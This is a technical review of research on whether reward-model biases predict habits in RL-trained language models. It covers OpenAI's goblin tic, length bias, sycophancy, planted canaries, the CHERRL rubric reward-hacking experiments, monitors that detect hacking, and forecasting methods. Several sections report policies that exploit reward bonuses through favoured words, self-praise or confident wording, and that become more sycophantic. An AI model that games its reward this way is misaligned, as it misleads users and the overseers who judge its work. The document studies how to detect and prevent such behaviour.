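For best-of-N, 113 reward models each chose from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices on seven standard tests. For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. The language model averaged 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

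| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu comparisons in their training data | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu models and trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu models and trained only on comparisons from another source, Skywork | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

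The benchmark identified very bad reward models, but its scores did not predict which of the nine in the first row would produce better policies. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the nine, 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 for the policy from the highest-scoring reward model.

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest scores of all 17 on the benchmark and in best-of-N, yet they barely improved the policy in PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that scored 54.5, about the same as the policy from a reward model that scored 21.9 on the benchmark. A reward model built on Tulu with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs led to a PPO score of 60.4, so differences in the comparison data don't explain the Llama result. The two reward models trained only on Skywork comparisons also did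 worse in PPO than their benchmark scores suggested, but their best-of-N results were unremarkable.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The lineages here are quite close, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model. In a separate test, reward models ranked text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did, and this preference might pull a policy in an unhelpful direction. The reward models from a different lineage ranked the starting policy's responses very well in best-of-N, so the problem isn't simply that they rank those responses badly. It may arise only after PPO has changed the policy, or on the prompts used in PPO.

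The experiment used only one starting policy, so it doesn't show whether the Llama-based reward models would do better with a Llama policy. The best reward model for a policy doesn't always come from the same model family. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model built on Llama produced the largest gain for Pythia-2.8B, which comes from an unrelated family.

Other benchmarks have less evidence behind them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise which answer suits a particular user. It reports that benchmark accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, and describes the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. These correlations come from only six reward models, and about a quarter of random orderings of six items would reach 0.37 or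 more. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both best-of-N and PPO, and leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.7 and 0.9.

Ma and colleagues used a very small policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, and no KL penalty. The results varied widely even with the same reward model and starting policy. With the largest Skywork reward model, the score on lifestyle questions rose from 0.15 to 0.36, while the score on questions about society fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

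The ranking of two reward models by the quality of the policies they produce can also change during training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares an off-the-shelf judge, which reasons before it answers, with a version trained further as a judge. The policy trained with the further-trained judge peaked at a quality rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

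### What a description of the reward model leaves out

An analysis of edited pairs might find that bold text adds 0.3 to a reward model's scores. If the scores of one policy's responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, adding bold raises a response's score by 0.6 standard deviations. If another policy's responses are more varied and their scores have a standard deviation of 3, the same edit raises the score by only 0.1 standard deviations. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the bonus would have about a sixth of the effect on the second policy, even though an accurate description of the reward model would be identical in both cases.

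A developer can measure how often a policy uses each feature by sampling the policy they intend to train. A feature that appears in a fraction p of the policy's answers to a prompt contributes p(1 − p) · (reward gap)² to the variance in reward on that prompt. With a reward gap of 0.8, bold text contributes 0.134 if the policy uses it in 30% of its answers, but only 0.013 if it uses it in 2%. These figures show which features currently separate the policy's high-scoring answers from its low-scoring ones, and a developer needs to measure them again for each new starting policy. They don't establish how well such measurements forecast changes in behaviour.

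Most of the experiments above measured overall quality rather than particular behaviours. The nine policies with PPO scores between 59.5 and 60.7 could differ greatly in how often they use bold text or flatter the user. Habits may also not be as hard to predict as quality. In the first experiment by Razin and colleagues, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, so it may be easier to predict how much a policy will raise its score than whether its answers will improve. But a policy could achieve the same rise by getting more facts right or by adding bold text, so a forecast of the score alone would not be enough to predict its habits.

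## Have biases found in reward models turned up in trained policies?

Some have, but there is less evidence than the number of known biases would suggest. In the best-documented case, OpenAI noticed a habit in its models before finding the reward that favoured it. In most of the others, researchers introduced the bias deliberately or used best-of-N instead of training. None of these studies recorded a prediction based on an ordinary reward model's measured biases, trained a policy against that reward model, and compared the result with the prediction.

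### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for particular phrases. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked OpenAI to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming until GPT-5.4, when it was larger and had an obvious pattern.

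One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instructions explain part of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. This comparison measures the reward gap within tasks. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, favouring the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

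That figure shows the direction of the gap but not its size, and in about a quarter of the datasets the gap was not positive. OpenAI also knew which words to look for, whereas an audit before training would have had to test a great many. OpenAI does not report how many other words had a positive gap in as many datasets but never spread, so we can't tell how many false alarms the same audit would have raised.

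The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Similar proportional growth from a much lower starting rate would still leave a much lower final rate, which is consistent with the 78-fold difference.

Reused outputs gave the words a second way to spread. Developers often use text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns by imitating examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward and the reused text may both have contributed.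 A forecast based only on the reward would have missed any effect of the reused text.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction against these words for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the personality was retired, but that is evidence about the personality's instructions rather than the reward. The diagnosis is convincing because the gap, the timing and the location of the habit all fit, but it was made after the fact, and nobody tested it by training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward.

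### Longer answers

A bias toward longer responses has appeared in both reward models and the policies trained with them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) studied three settings in which reinforcement learning raised the reward, and found that the gains came largely from longer responses. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting policy.

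Later work has looked at subtler features, mostly in the reward models themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines jargon and vagueness, among other biases. To test vagueness, a language model rewrites an answer to mention many aspects of a topic without much detail, then rewrites the vague answer to be more concrete at roughly the same length. The second rewrite helps separate the effect of vagueness from that of length. Reber and colleagues similarly rewrite twice to cancel the side effects of editing.

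A forecast that assumed reward models favour length would now often be wrong. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about 170 words, and the same correct answer expanded to about 480 words. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer over the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

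Even for a single reward model, the direction of a length bias can depend on how it is measured. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalised wordiness in the mathematics test, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the varied responses in RewardBench 2. That correlation mixes different prompts and levels of quality, so it is not a reward gap for any policy. Someone could use these results to predict that training on this reward model would make a policy's answers either longer or shorter.

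### Which way sycophancy moves

Shapira and colleagues come closer to a forecast. Their covariance theorem implies that, under weak optimisation, sycophancy should move in the direction of the reward gap. To test this, they measured the gap on each prompt.

The prompts come from SycophancyEval, which takes questions from existing tests such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and adds pressure from the user. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another version, the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

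For each prompt, a language model wrote 128 responses, half with instructions to support the user's view and half with instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored them. The responses written to support the user's view had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

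This procedure produces many sycophantic answers even on prompts where a policy rarely gives them. However, the policy would not write these responses on its own, so the result only approximates its reward gap. The agreeing responses may also be warmer or more assertive. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment strength, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

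They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a separate policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained only by imitation. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the others.

Some of this success is built in, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gap came from one model's responses to explicit instructions, and it correctly predicted the direction of change in a different model's ordinary responses. Best-of-N depends on the highest scores rather than the average, which could in theory reverse the direction, but such reversals did not dominate here. The result covers two large groups of prompts, so it doesn't show how often the direction was right for a single prompt, or whether a larger gap led to a larger change.

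The evidence from actual training is much weaker. Shapira and colleagues compared the same starting policy with a public version trained with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. They do not say that its developers trained it against any of the three reward models they had measured. The measured gap was negative on most prompts, so a simple count would have predicted less sycophancy. That count leaves out the size of each gap and how often the policy already agreed, so the rise doesn't contradict the theory, though it doesn't confirm a forecast either.

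### A planted bias that barely moved the policy

Researchers who plant a bias know where it came from and can follow it into the policy. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) did this in *Behavioral Canaries* because they wanted a way to detect whether a company had used customers' private documents in reinforcement learning.

Researchers inserted a marker into a document and added an instruction to the user's question that tied the marker to an odd pattern, such as a string of random capital letters. When the marker was present, simulated feedback slightly favoured answers with the pattern. An answer normally had a 60% or 40% chance of approval, depending on a rough measure of quality, and the bias could shift that chance by up to 10 percentage points. About 1% of the training examples carried the marker. The researchers trained reward models on this feedback, then used PPO or GRPO to train small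 policies of about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters against them.

Chen and colleagues measured the reward model's bias by comparing its scores for answers containing the pattern with and without the marker in the document. The difference was 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a dataset of meeting summaries. For the policy, they measured how much the marker raised the log-probability of the pattern, and found increases of 0.08 and 0.12. They divided these increases by the reward model's score differences, concluded that the policy reflects about 17% to 23% of the reward model's signal, and described reinforcement learning as a "lossy transmission channel".

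The percentages have no clear meaning because they compare numbers in different units. The reward model's bias is in points of reward, while the policy's shift is in natural-log units of probability. Multiplying both the rewards and β by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but cut the "transmission" from 17% to 1.7%.

The reweighting formula supplies a conversion, since it expects log-odds to shift by the reward lead divided by β. The default KL coefficients in this study were 0.01 for PPO and 0.04 for GRPO, which gives the following comparison:

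| Dataset | Bias in the reward model | Shift expected at β = 0.01 | Shift expected at β = 0.04 | Shift measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.48 | 48 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Meeting summaries | 0.53 | 53 | 13 | 0.12 |

By this standard, the policies shifted by less than 1% of the expected amount. The expected shifts are rough estimates. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a pattern that starts at −30 can gain at most 30, and a predicted gain of 48 means that the best policy would almost always use the pattern. Because GRPO standardises rewards, the figure for β = 0.04 applies only if the rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.

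Another problem with the 0.48 is that it compares scores for two different prompts. A reward model that scored every answer higher when the document had a marker would show a large bias by this measure without changing the policy. Chen and colleagues made this less likely by adjusting the feedback so that examples with and without the marker had similar average rewards. A better measure would be how much higher answers with the pattern score than answers without it when the marker is present, minus the same difference when it is absent.

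Chen and colleagues describe the weak effect as consistent with the KL penalty, but with coefficients this small, the penalty would allow a far larger shift. It seems more likely that training ended long before the policy approached its optimum. Each policy was trained for one pass over data in which about 1% of examples had the marker. The training questions included an instruction to use the pattern, so that the policy would produce it often enough to learn from the reward. The shift was smaller when 0.5% of examples had the marker and close to zero at 0.1%, although fewer marked examples would also weaken the reward model's bias.

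A shift of 0.08 makes the pattern about 8% more likely. If the policy used it once per million answers before, it would now use it 1.08 times per million. A developer who found the bias in the reward model and predicted that the policy would use the pattern noticeably often would have been wrong.

The effect also varied between runs. Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies per dataset, half with the marked documents and half without. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without them correctly flagged 67% of the others on question answering and 60% on meeting summaries. The rest were hard to tell apart from policies that had never seen the marker. Each run had its own reward model, documents and random seed, so the variation could have arisen in training either the reward model or the policy. As a result, a single training run can fail to show an effect that exists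 on average.

### The same bonus for different habits

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted much stronger biases, and most of them spread. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges, both based on the language model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each response against a rubric. The other checks whether the response has a chosen feature, and if so, adds a bonus:

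reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

They tested four kinds of feature: a favoured word or phrase (such as "empower" or "feel free"), a warm closing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (general instructions) and HealthBench (health questions), which gave eight settings. They trained policies with no bonus for comparison.

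The policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The two exceptions were the warm closing on general instructions and the fixed format on health questions. Since the bonus was always 0.5, an analysis of edited pairs would have found the same sensitivity to the feature in all eight settings, apart from errors by the judges.

Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures passed a threshold. The first is the average bonus per response. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so their thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 mean the judge found the feature in about 16% to 24% of responses. The second is the feature's prevalence among the highest-scoring responses, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. They tried all twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The "onset" therefore marks when a feature became fairly common, whether or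 not quality had started to fall.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (range over the twelve combinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Favoured word | 1.09 | Step 116 (115 to 161) |
| General instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | Step 301 (301 to 443) |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 (478 to 492) |
| Health questions | Warm closing | 1.02 | Step 68 (68 to 79) |
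| Health questions | Favoured phrase | 0.91 | Step 91 (91 to 95) |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 (460 to 466) |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to accompany good responses in the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in a response with a rubric score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in any other response. A value below 1 means that responses with the feature were poor more often than responses without it.

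Within each dataset, features with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. If the two were unrelated, both sets of three would be ordered this way by chance one time in 36. The pattern is consistent with the reward gap driving the early spread of a habit. The gap here is the 0.5 bonus plus the difference in rubric score between responses with and without the feature, and a low odds ratio suggests that this difference is negative. Self-praise earned the same bonus as the favoured words but mostly came with worse answers, so its onset came several hundred steps later.

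Six settings are too few to rule out other explanations. The odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature was at the start, which should also affect how quickly it spreads. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the two failed biases were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover in the time available. A longer run might have turned those two false positives into true positives.

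Once a feature began to spread, its rate usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format. To find out why, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature. It succeeded at least 95% of the time with the other three but only 66% with the format. A policy may therefore be slow to adopt a feature it has trouble producing, even when the reward for it is high, though this rests on one feature in one dataset.

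The size of the bonus had less effect than one might expect. The format's prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Larger bonuses could lead to an earlier onset, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear. GRPO may partly explain the limited effect of bonus size, because its standardisation largely cancels the size of a bonus that causes most of the variation within a group. The reweighting formula, which has the bonus in an exponent, would poorly predict the speed of these runs.

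The policies that learned the rewarded features also did worse at their tasks than the policy trained without a bonus. On a test of instruction following, the policy without a bonus scored 33.3, compared with 27.3 for those rewarded for favoured words or format and 23.7 for the one rewarded for self-praise. On health questions, the scores were 47.4 without a bonus, 44.4 with the favoured phrase, 43.2 with the warm closing and 36.1 with self-praise. In both datasets, self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered scores the most, so a short training run would have missed the most harmful habit.

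Monitors can find such habits in training logs even when nobody has identified them beforehand. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, without telling it which feature earned the bonus. The best version of the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

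CHERRL is the strongest evidence here that a bias in the reward can cause a habit in a policy, because the researchers chose the bias and kept the rest of the setup fixed. It is also an easy case, because the bonus is large, consistent and separate from quality. An ordinary reward model's bias may be smaller, vary from prompt to prompt and be hard to separate from qualities the model should reward.

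### Taking a bias out

The reverse experiment would start with a reward model that has a natural bias, remove the bias, and train one policy against each version. If only the policy trained against the original developed the matching habit, the bias would be the likely cause. Two studies from 2026 carry out the first part, removing natural biases from reward models.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to remove reward models' preference for formatting. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one version in Markdown and the other in plain text. They looked for SAE features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version, and set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Most of the leading candidates were in the second to fourth layers of the network. One of them responds to the double asterisks that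 mark bold text.

Sun and colleagues tested six reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The incorrect answer has the better formatting in hard comparisons, and the correct answer does in easy ones. After their SAE-based edit, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on the easy ones. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by only 1 point. They also tried subtracting the average difference in activity between the Markdown and plain versions, without an SAE. This reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

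The edit left most of the bias in place. Before the edit, the six reward models averaged 88% accuracy on the easy comparisons and 46% on the hard ones, a difference of 42 points. The edit reduced this difference to about 30 points. If formatting causes the whole difference, the edit removed less than a third of its effect.

Fein and colleagues used a simpler method. They found a direction for length by subtracting the average internal state for concise answers from the average for wordy ones, then removed that direction from the state just before the reward model computes its score. They did the same for expressions of uncertainty and for the position of an answer in a list. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The edit made this drop smaller, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one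 point.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they otherwise ranked correctly. Removing a direction for agreement made them less likely to favour wrong suggestions, but it also either made them less likely to favour correct ones or had other unwanted side effects. If one internal direction carries both a bias and useful information, an analysis can identify the bias without showing the developer how to remove it and keep the information.

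Neither study trained a policy afterwards. Sun and colleagues tested only the reward models' choices between existing responses. Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, with 64 candidate answers per prompt. On general prompts, the edit reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. So the edit affected which answers the reward model selected, but the correlations were already small, and Fein and colleagues say they did not examine how policies learn biases during RLHF.

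A policy trained against an edited reward model might keep the habit anyway, if the habit accompanies its better answers. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that takes this into account. To stop a behaviour from becoming more common on a prompt, one subtracts a penalty from every response that shows it:

penalty = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r / β) over responses with and without the behaviour, and no penalty is needed if m₁ is smaller than m₀. In the earlier example, where bold text accompanied correct answers, this formula gives the 0.54 penalty that kept bold at 50%. The penalty depends on β and the reference policy, so no single edit to a reward model is right for every policy. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. They cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made answers less sycophantic,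 but that work also used best-of-N.

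## Can a change in behaviour be forecast before training starts?

A change in behaviour can be forecast, at least in part, before training starts. In four works from 2026, researchers made forecasts from information available before a training run, then trained the policies and compared them with the forecasts. The forecasts range from the spread of one named habit to an approximation of the whole trained policy, and they differ in how much earlier training they rely on.

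### Prevalence and advantage before the first update

Reflection trained its open-weight language model, Beam, for safety, accuracy and helpfulness using programmatic checks, judges with rubrics, and generative reward models calibrated to human ratings. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company forecast which habits this training would spread. The method borrows from population genetics, where the spread of a gene variant depends on how common it already is and how much advantage it gives.

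For a behaviour, the corresponding quantities are its prevalence p (π in Reflection) and its advantage g. The advantage is the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO divides by the same standard deviation, so g measures the reward gap on the scale used in training.

In Reflection's model, each batch changes the log-weight of a behaviour by κη · p · (average advantage of the responses that show it). The constant κη stands for everything in the training recipe that sets the pace. If responses with the behaviour score g standard deviations above the others, their average advantage over the whole group is g(1 − p), and that of the others is −gp. The log-weight of the behaviour therefore rises by κη · g · p(1 − p), and the log-weight of the alternatives falls by the same amount. The log-odds L are the difference between the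 two, which gives

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1 − p)

where t counts batches. A behaviour with a positive g spreads, one with a negative g declines, and one with a g near zero stays about as common as it was.

Reflection measures p and g before training by scoring a few dozen groups of responses. It fits κη to one finished run and reuses the value for other runs. The forecast therefore needs very little data about the new run, but the developer must already have trained at least one policy with a similar recipe.

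In the invented example of bold text, the prevalence is 30% and the reward gap is 0.8. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.6, g is 0.5. If κη is 0.01, the equation gives a forecast of about 40% bold text after 200 batches. A behaviour that starts at 1% with the same advantage would reach only 1.02% in that time.

### Why rare behaviours spread slowly

The difference comes from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a behaviour at 50% prevalence and 0.0099 for one at 1%. Training therefore changes the log-odds of the rarer behaviour about 25 times more slowly. The table continues the example, with the third column calculated assuming no KL penalty and a constant g, and the last column calculated from the reweighting formula.

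| Starting prevalence | p(1 − p) | Batches needed to reach 50% | Prevalence in the best policy, with a lead of five β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 360 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1,330 | 94% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 10,800 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 101,000 | 13% |

A behaviour that starts at 1% spends 88% of its 10,800 batches getting to 10%, so someone who watched only the first few hundred batches could easily conclude that it wasn't spreading.

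Unlike Reflection's equation, the reweighting formula has no factor of p(1 − p), so a constant reward lead of 5β adds 5 to the log-odds of any behaviour, however rare. The two results are compatible because the formula describes the policy at the end of training, while Reflection's equation describes how fast the policy changes. Rare behaviours change slowly for the same reason that the logits of rare responses do. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on training models to explore, gives a similar rule for log-probabilities.

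A KL penalty connects the two results. In the simple case where every response with the behaviour has the same lead in reward, the penalty reduces the effective lead to

lead − β · (change in log-odds so far)

The push stops when the log-odds have changed by lead / β. This is the same shift as in the reweighting formula, and it doesn't depend on the starting prevalence. Starting prevalence affects only how long the policy takes to make this change, but for a rare behaviour that can be far longer than any real training run.

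The figure of 25 also assumes that both behaviours have the same g. If a behaviour causes all the variation in score within a group, GRPO's division makes g about 10 at a prevalence of 1% and 2 at 50%, so the rarer behaviour changes only about 5 times more slowly. A network shares its parameters between responses, so reinforcing a common behaviour may also make a similar but rarer one more frequent. The equation includes this effect only to the extent that the fitted constant absorbs it.

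Reflection's training of Beam shows why starting prevalence matters. Reflection wanted Beam to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, but the starting policy rarely declined anything. Reflection therefore added examples, two thirds of them refusals to guess, to the supervised fine-tuning data. For reinforcement learning, it chose questions whose sampled answers received different rewards, and kept the hardest of these only if the policy sometimes declined them. Without this preparation, there would have been almost no admissions of ignorance to reward.

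### What the 318 runs tested

Applying the same reasoning to the reward itself gives

dR/dt = κη · σ_R

where R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of the scores within a group. The reward rises quickly while the policy's responses still differ in score, in line with what Razin and colleagues found about reward variance, and levels off as the differences disappear.

Reflection tested this equation on 318 post-training runs, with κη fitted to only one of them. The predicted gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, so the equation accounts for about 62% of the variation in gains. The baseline was the pass@k ceiling, the level a policy would reach if it always succeeded wherever at least one of k attempts succeeds now. Its correlation with the actual gains was 0.46, which accounts for about 21% of the variation.

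This is strong evidence about rewards, but the evidence about habits is weaker. Reflection compared forecasts with the observed rates of several misbehaviours that its graders can detect. It reports that the equation predicted whether each would become more or less common under different reward functions. It doesn't say how many misbehaviours the comparison covered, how often the forecasts were wrong, or how far off the predicted amounts were.

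The comparison between reward functions is the more useful part for a developer, because changing the reward changes g, and the developer can measure g again before training. Reflection used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that would reduce "template-heavy scaffolding" and unnecessary Markdown, which is similar to the bold text in this example.

A forecast from step 0 can still fail if g changes as the policy changes. Reflection's earlier reward for factual questions had five levels, from confident correct answers down to confident wrong ones, and the judge inferred confidence from the wording. The policy learned to exploit this, and Reflection switched to three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. A few dozen groups of responses from the starting policy would reveal such a weakness only if that policy already used the exploitable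 wording fairly often.

### Building the new policy from old ones

Reflection's equation works only for a behaviour that someone has already named. PoEM, a method from Hamidieh and colleagues, approximates the whole policy that a new reward would produce. A developer could sample responses from the approximation and count bold text or any other feature, without choosing the features in advance.

The method starts with a collection of policies that developers have already trained from one reference policy, each on a different reward. For policy k, the log-ratio is

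φ_k(x, y) = log π_k(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

It is positive for responses that training made more likely. By the same algebra that underlies DPO, β · φ_k is the reward for which policy k would be optimal, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. If the new reward is a sum of the old ones with weights α_k, and each old policy is optimal for its own reward, then the best policy for the new reward is proportional to

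π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ α_k · φ_k(x, y))

A new reward model is rarely an exact sum of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore estimate the weights by regression. They use the new reward model to score a calibration set with several responses to each prompt, and subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the log-ratios. They then choose the weights that minimise

Σ (r − β · Σ α_k · φ_k)² + λ · Σ α_k²

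The outer sum in the first term runs over the calibration responses, and the second term discourages large weights. The new reward model has to score only the calibration responses, whereas in ordinary training it would score every response the policy writes.

Before using the result, they calculate a coverage score on responses that they left out of the regression:

coverage = 1 − Σ (r − predicted r)² / Σ r²

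A score of 1 means that the old policies' log-ratios account for all the differences in the new reward, and a score near 0 means they account for almost none. If coverage is high enough, the method generates text by adding the weighted log-ratios to the reference policy's log-probabilities at each token. This only approximates the formula for whole responses, but correcting for the approximation did not bring the result closer to the trained policy in the cases Hamidieh and colleagues checked.

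### PoEM with real reward models

The policies in most of these experiments were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. In the experiments with learned reward models, Hamidieh and colleagues trained the policies with PPO. The method worked well when the new reward was a mixture of the old ones. Across eight mixtures of four leading reward models and three mixtures of ArmoRM's helpfulness and safety scores, it recovered a median of 78% to 108% of the trained policy's reward gain, depending on the set of mixtures and how the researchers chose the weights. For all 11 mixtures, the approximation was closer to the trained policy in KL divergence than the reference policy was.

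A more realistic test was to predict the result of training on a reward model outside the collection, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, by combining policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The combination matched the reward gain of the policy trained on the large model. It was also closer to that policy than a second training run on the large model was, perhaps because averaging several policies cancels some of the noise of individual runs. With nine policies trained on reward models from other groups, the method recovered less of the gain, but the combination was still closer to the target policy than any of the nine alone.

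Coverage helped identify which forecasts to trust. Hamidieh and colleagues tested forecasts on 50 held-out rewards, some learned and some programmatic. They counted a forecast as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and also ended no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Forecasts failed in 3 of the 23 cases with better coverage and 15 of the 27 with worse coverage. The usual threshold for better coverage was 0.3, but all ten of the diverse reward models fell below it, so Hamidieh and colleagues split that group at its median. In another group, coverage was near zero but the forecasts still recovered more than half of the gain, because the reward models largely agreed with one another.

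Training on the ten diverse reward models changed the policies in more similar ways than the rewards themselves would suggest. When each reward model was held out in turn, the other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in its scores, while the other nine policies' log-ratios explained 88% of the variation in the log-ratio of the policy trained on it. Training may mostly amplify a few tendencies that the reference policy already has, in which case many peculiarities of a reward model would have little effect on the policy. The policies were small and the runs short, so they might differ more with larger models or longer training.

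The method also predicted some behaviours directly. Hamidieh and colleagues trained policies to solve maths problems with different weights on correctness and brevity. The forecasts came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length, while the best single policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. But the rewards measured both behaviours explicitly, so neither was a side effect.

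A forecast can be right about the reward and still wrong about the policy. For policies trained by DPO on mixtures of programmatic rewards, the approximation recovered most of the reward gain after its strength was adjusted. But it earned the reward in a different way, and was closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was in only 13 of 32 cases.

Hamidieh and colleagues state that they did not test whether PoEM predicts unintended effects. They also explain how the coverage score could miss a rare exploit. If one response in 10,000 uses an exploit that the new reward model scores 10β higher than the regression predicts, about 69% of the best policy's responses would use it under the reweighting formula. A calibration set of 1,600 responses, about the size of one they used, would contain no example of the exploit 85% of the time, in which case the coverage score would be no worse.

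### Reading the comparisons before DPO

DPO does not train a separate reward model, so Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined the preference pairs instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions and trained an SAE on the activations of this starting policy. They then ran about 260,000 pairs from the open Dolci dataset through the policy and the SAE, and looked for features that were more active on the chosen responses than on the rejected ones.

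SAE features can be very narrow, so they grouped features that were often active together into 814 clusters. For each pair of responses and each feature, they recorded +1 if the feature was active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's signal for a pair is the average of these values over its features. A positive signal means the chosen response shows more of whatever the cluster represents.

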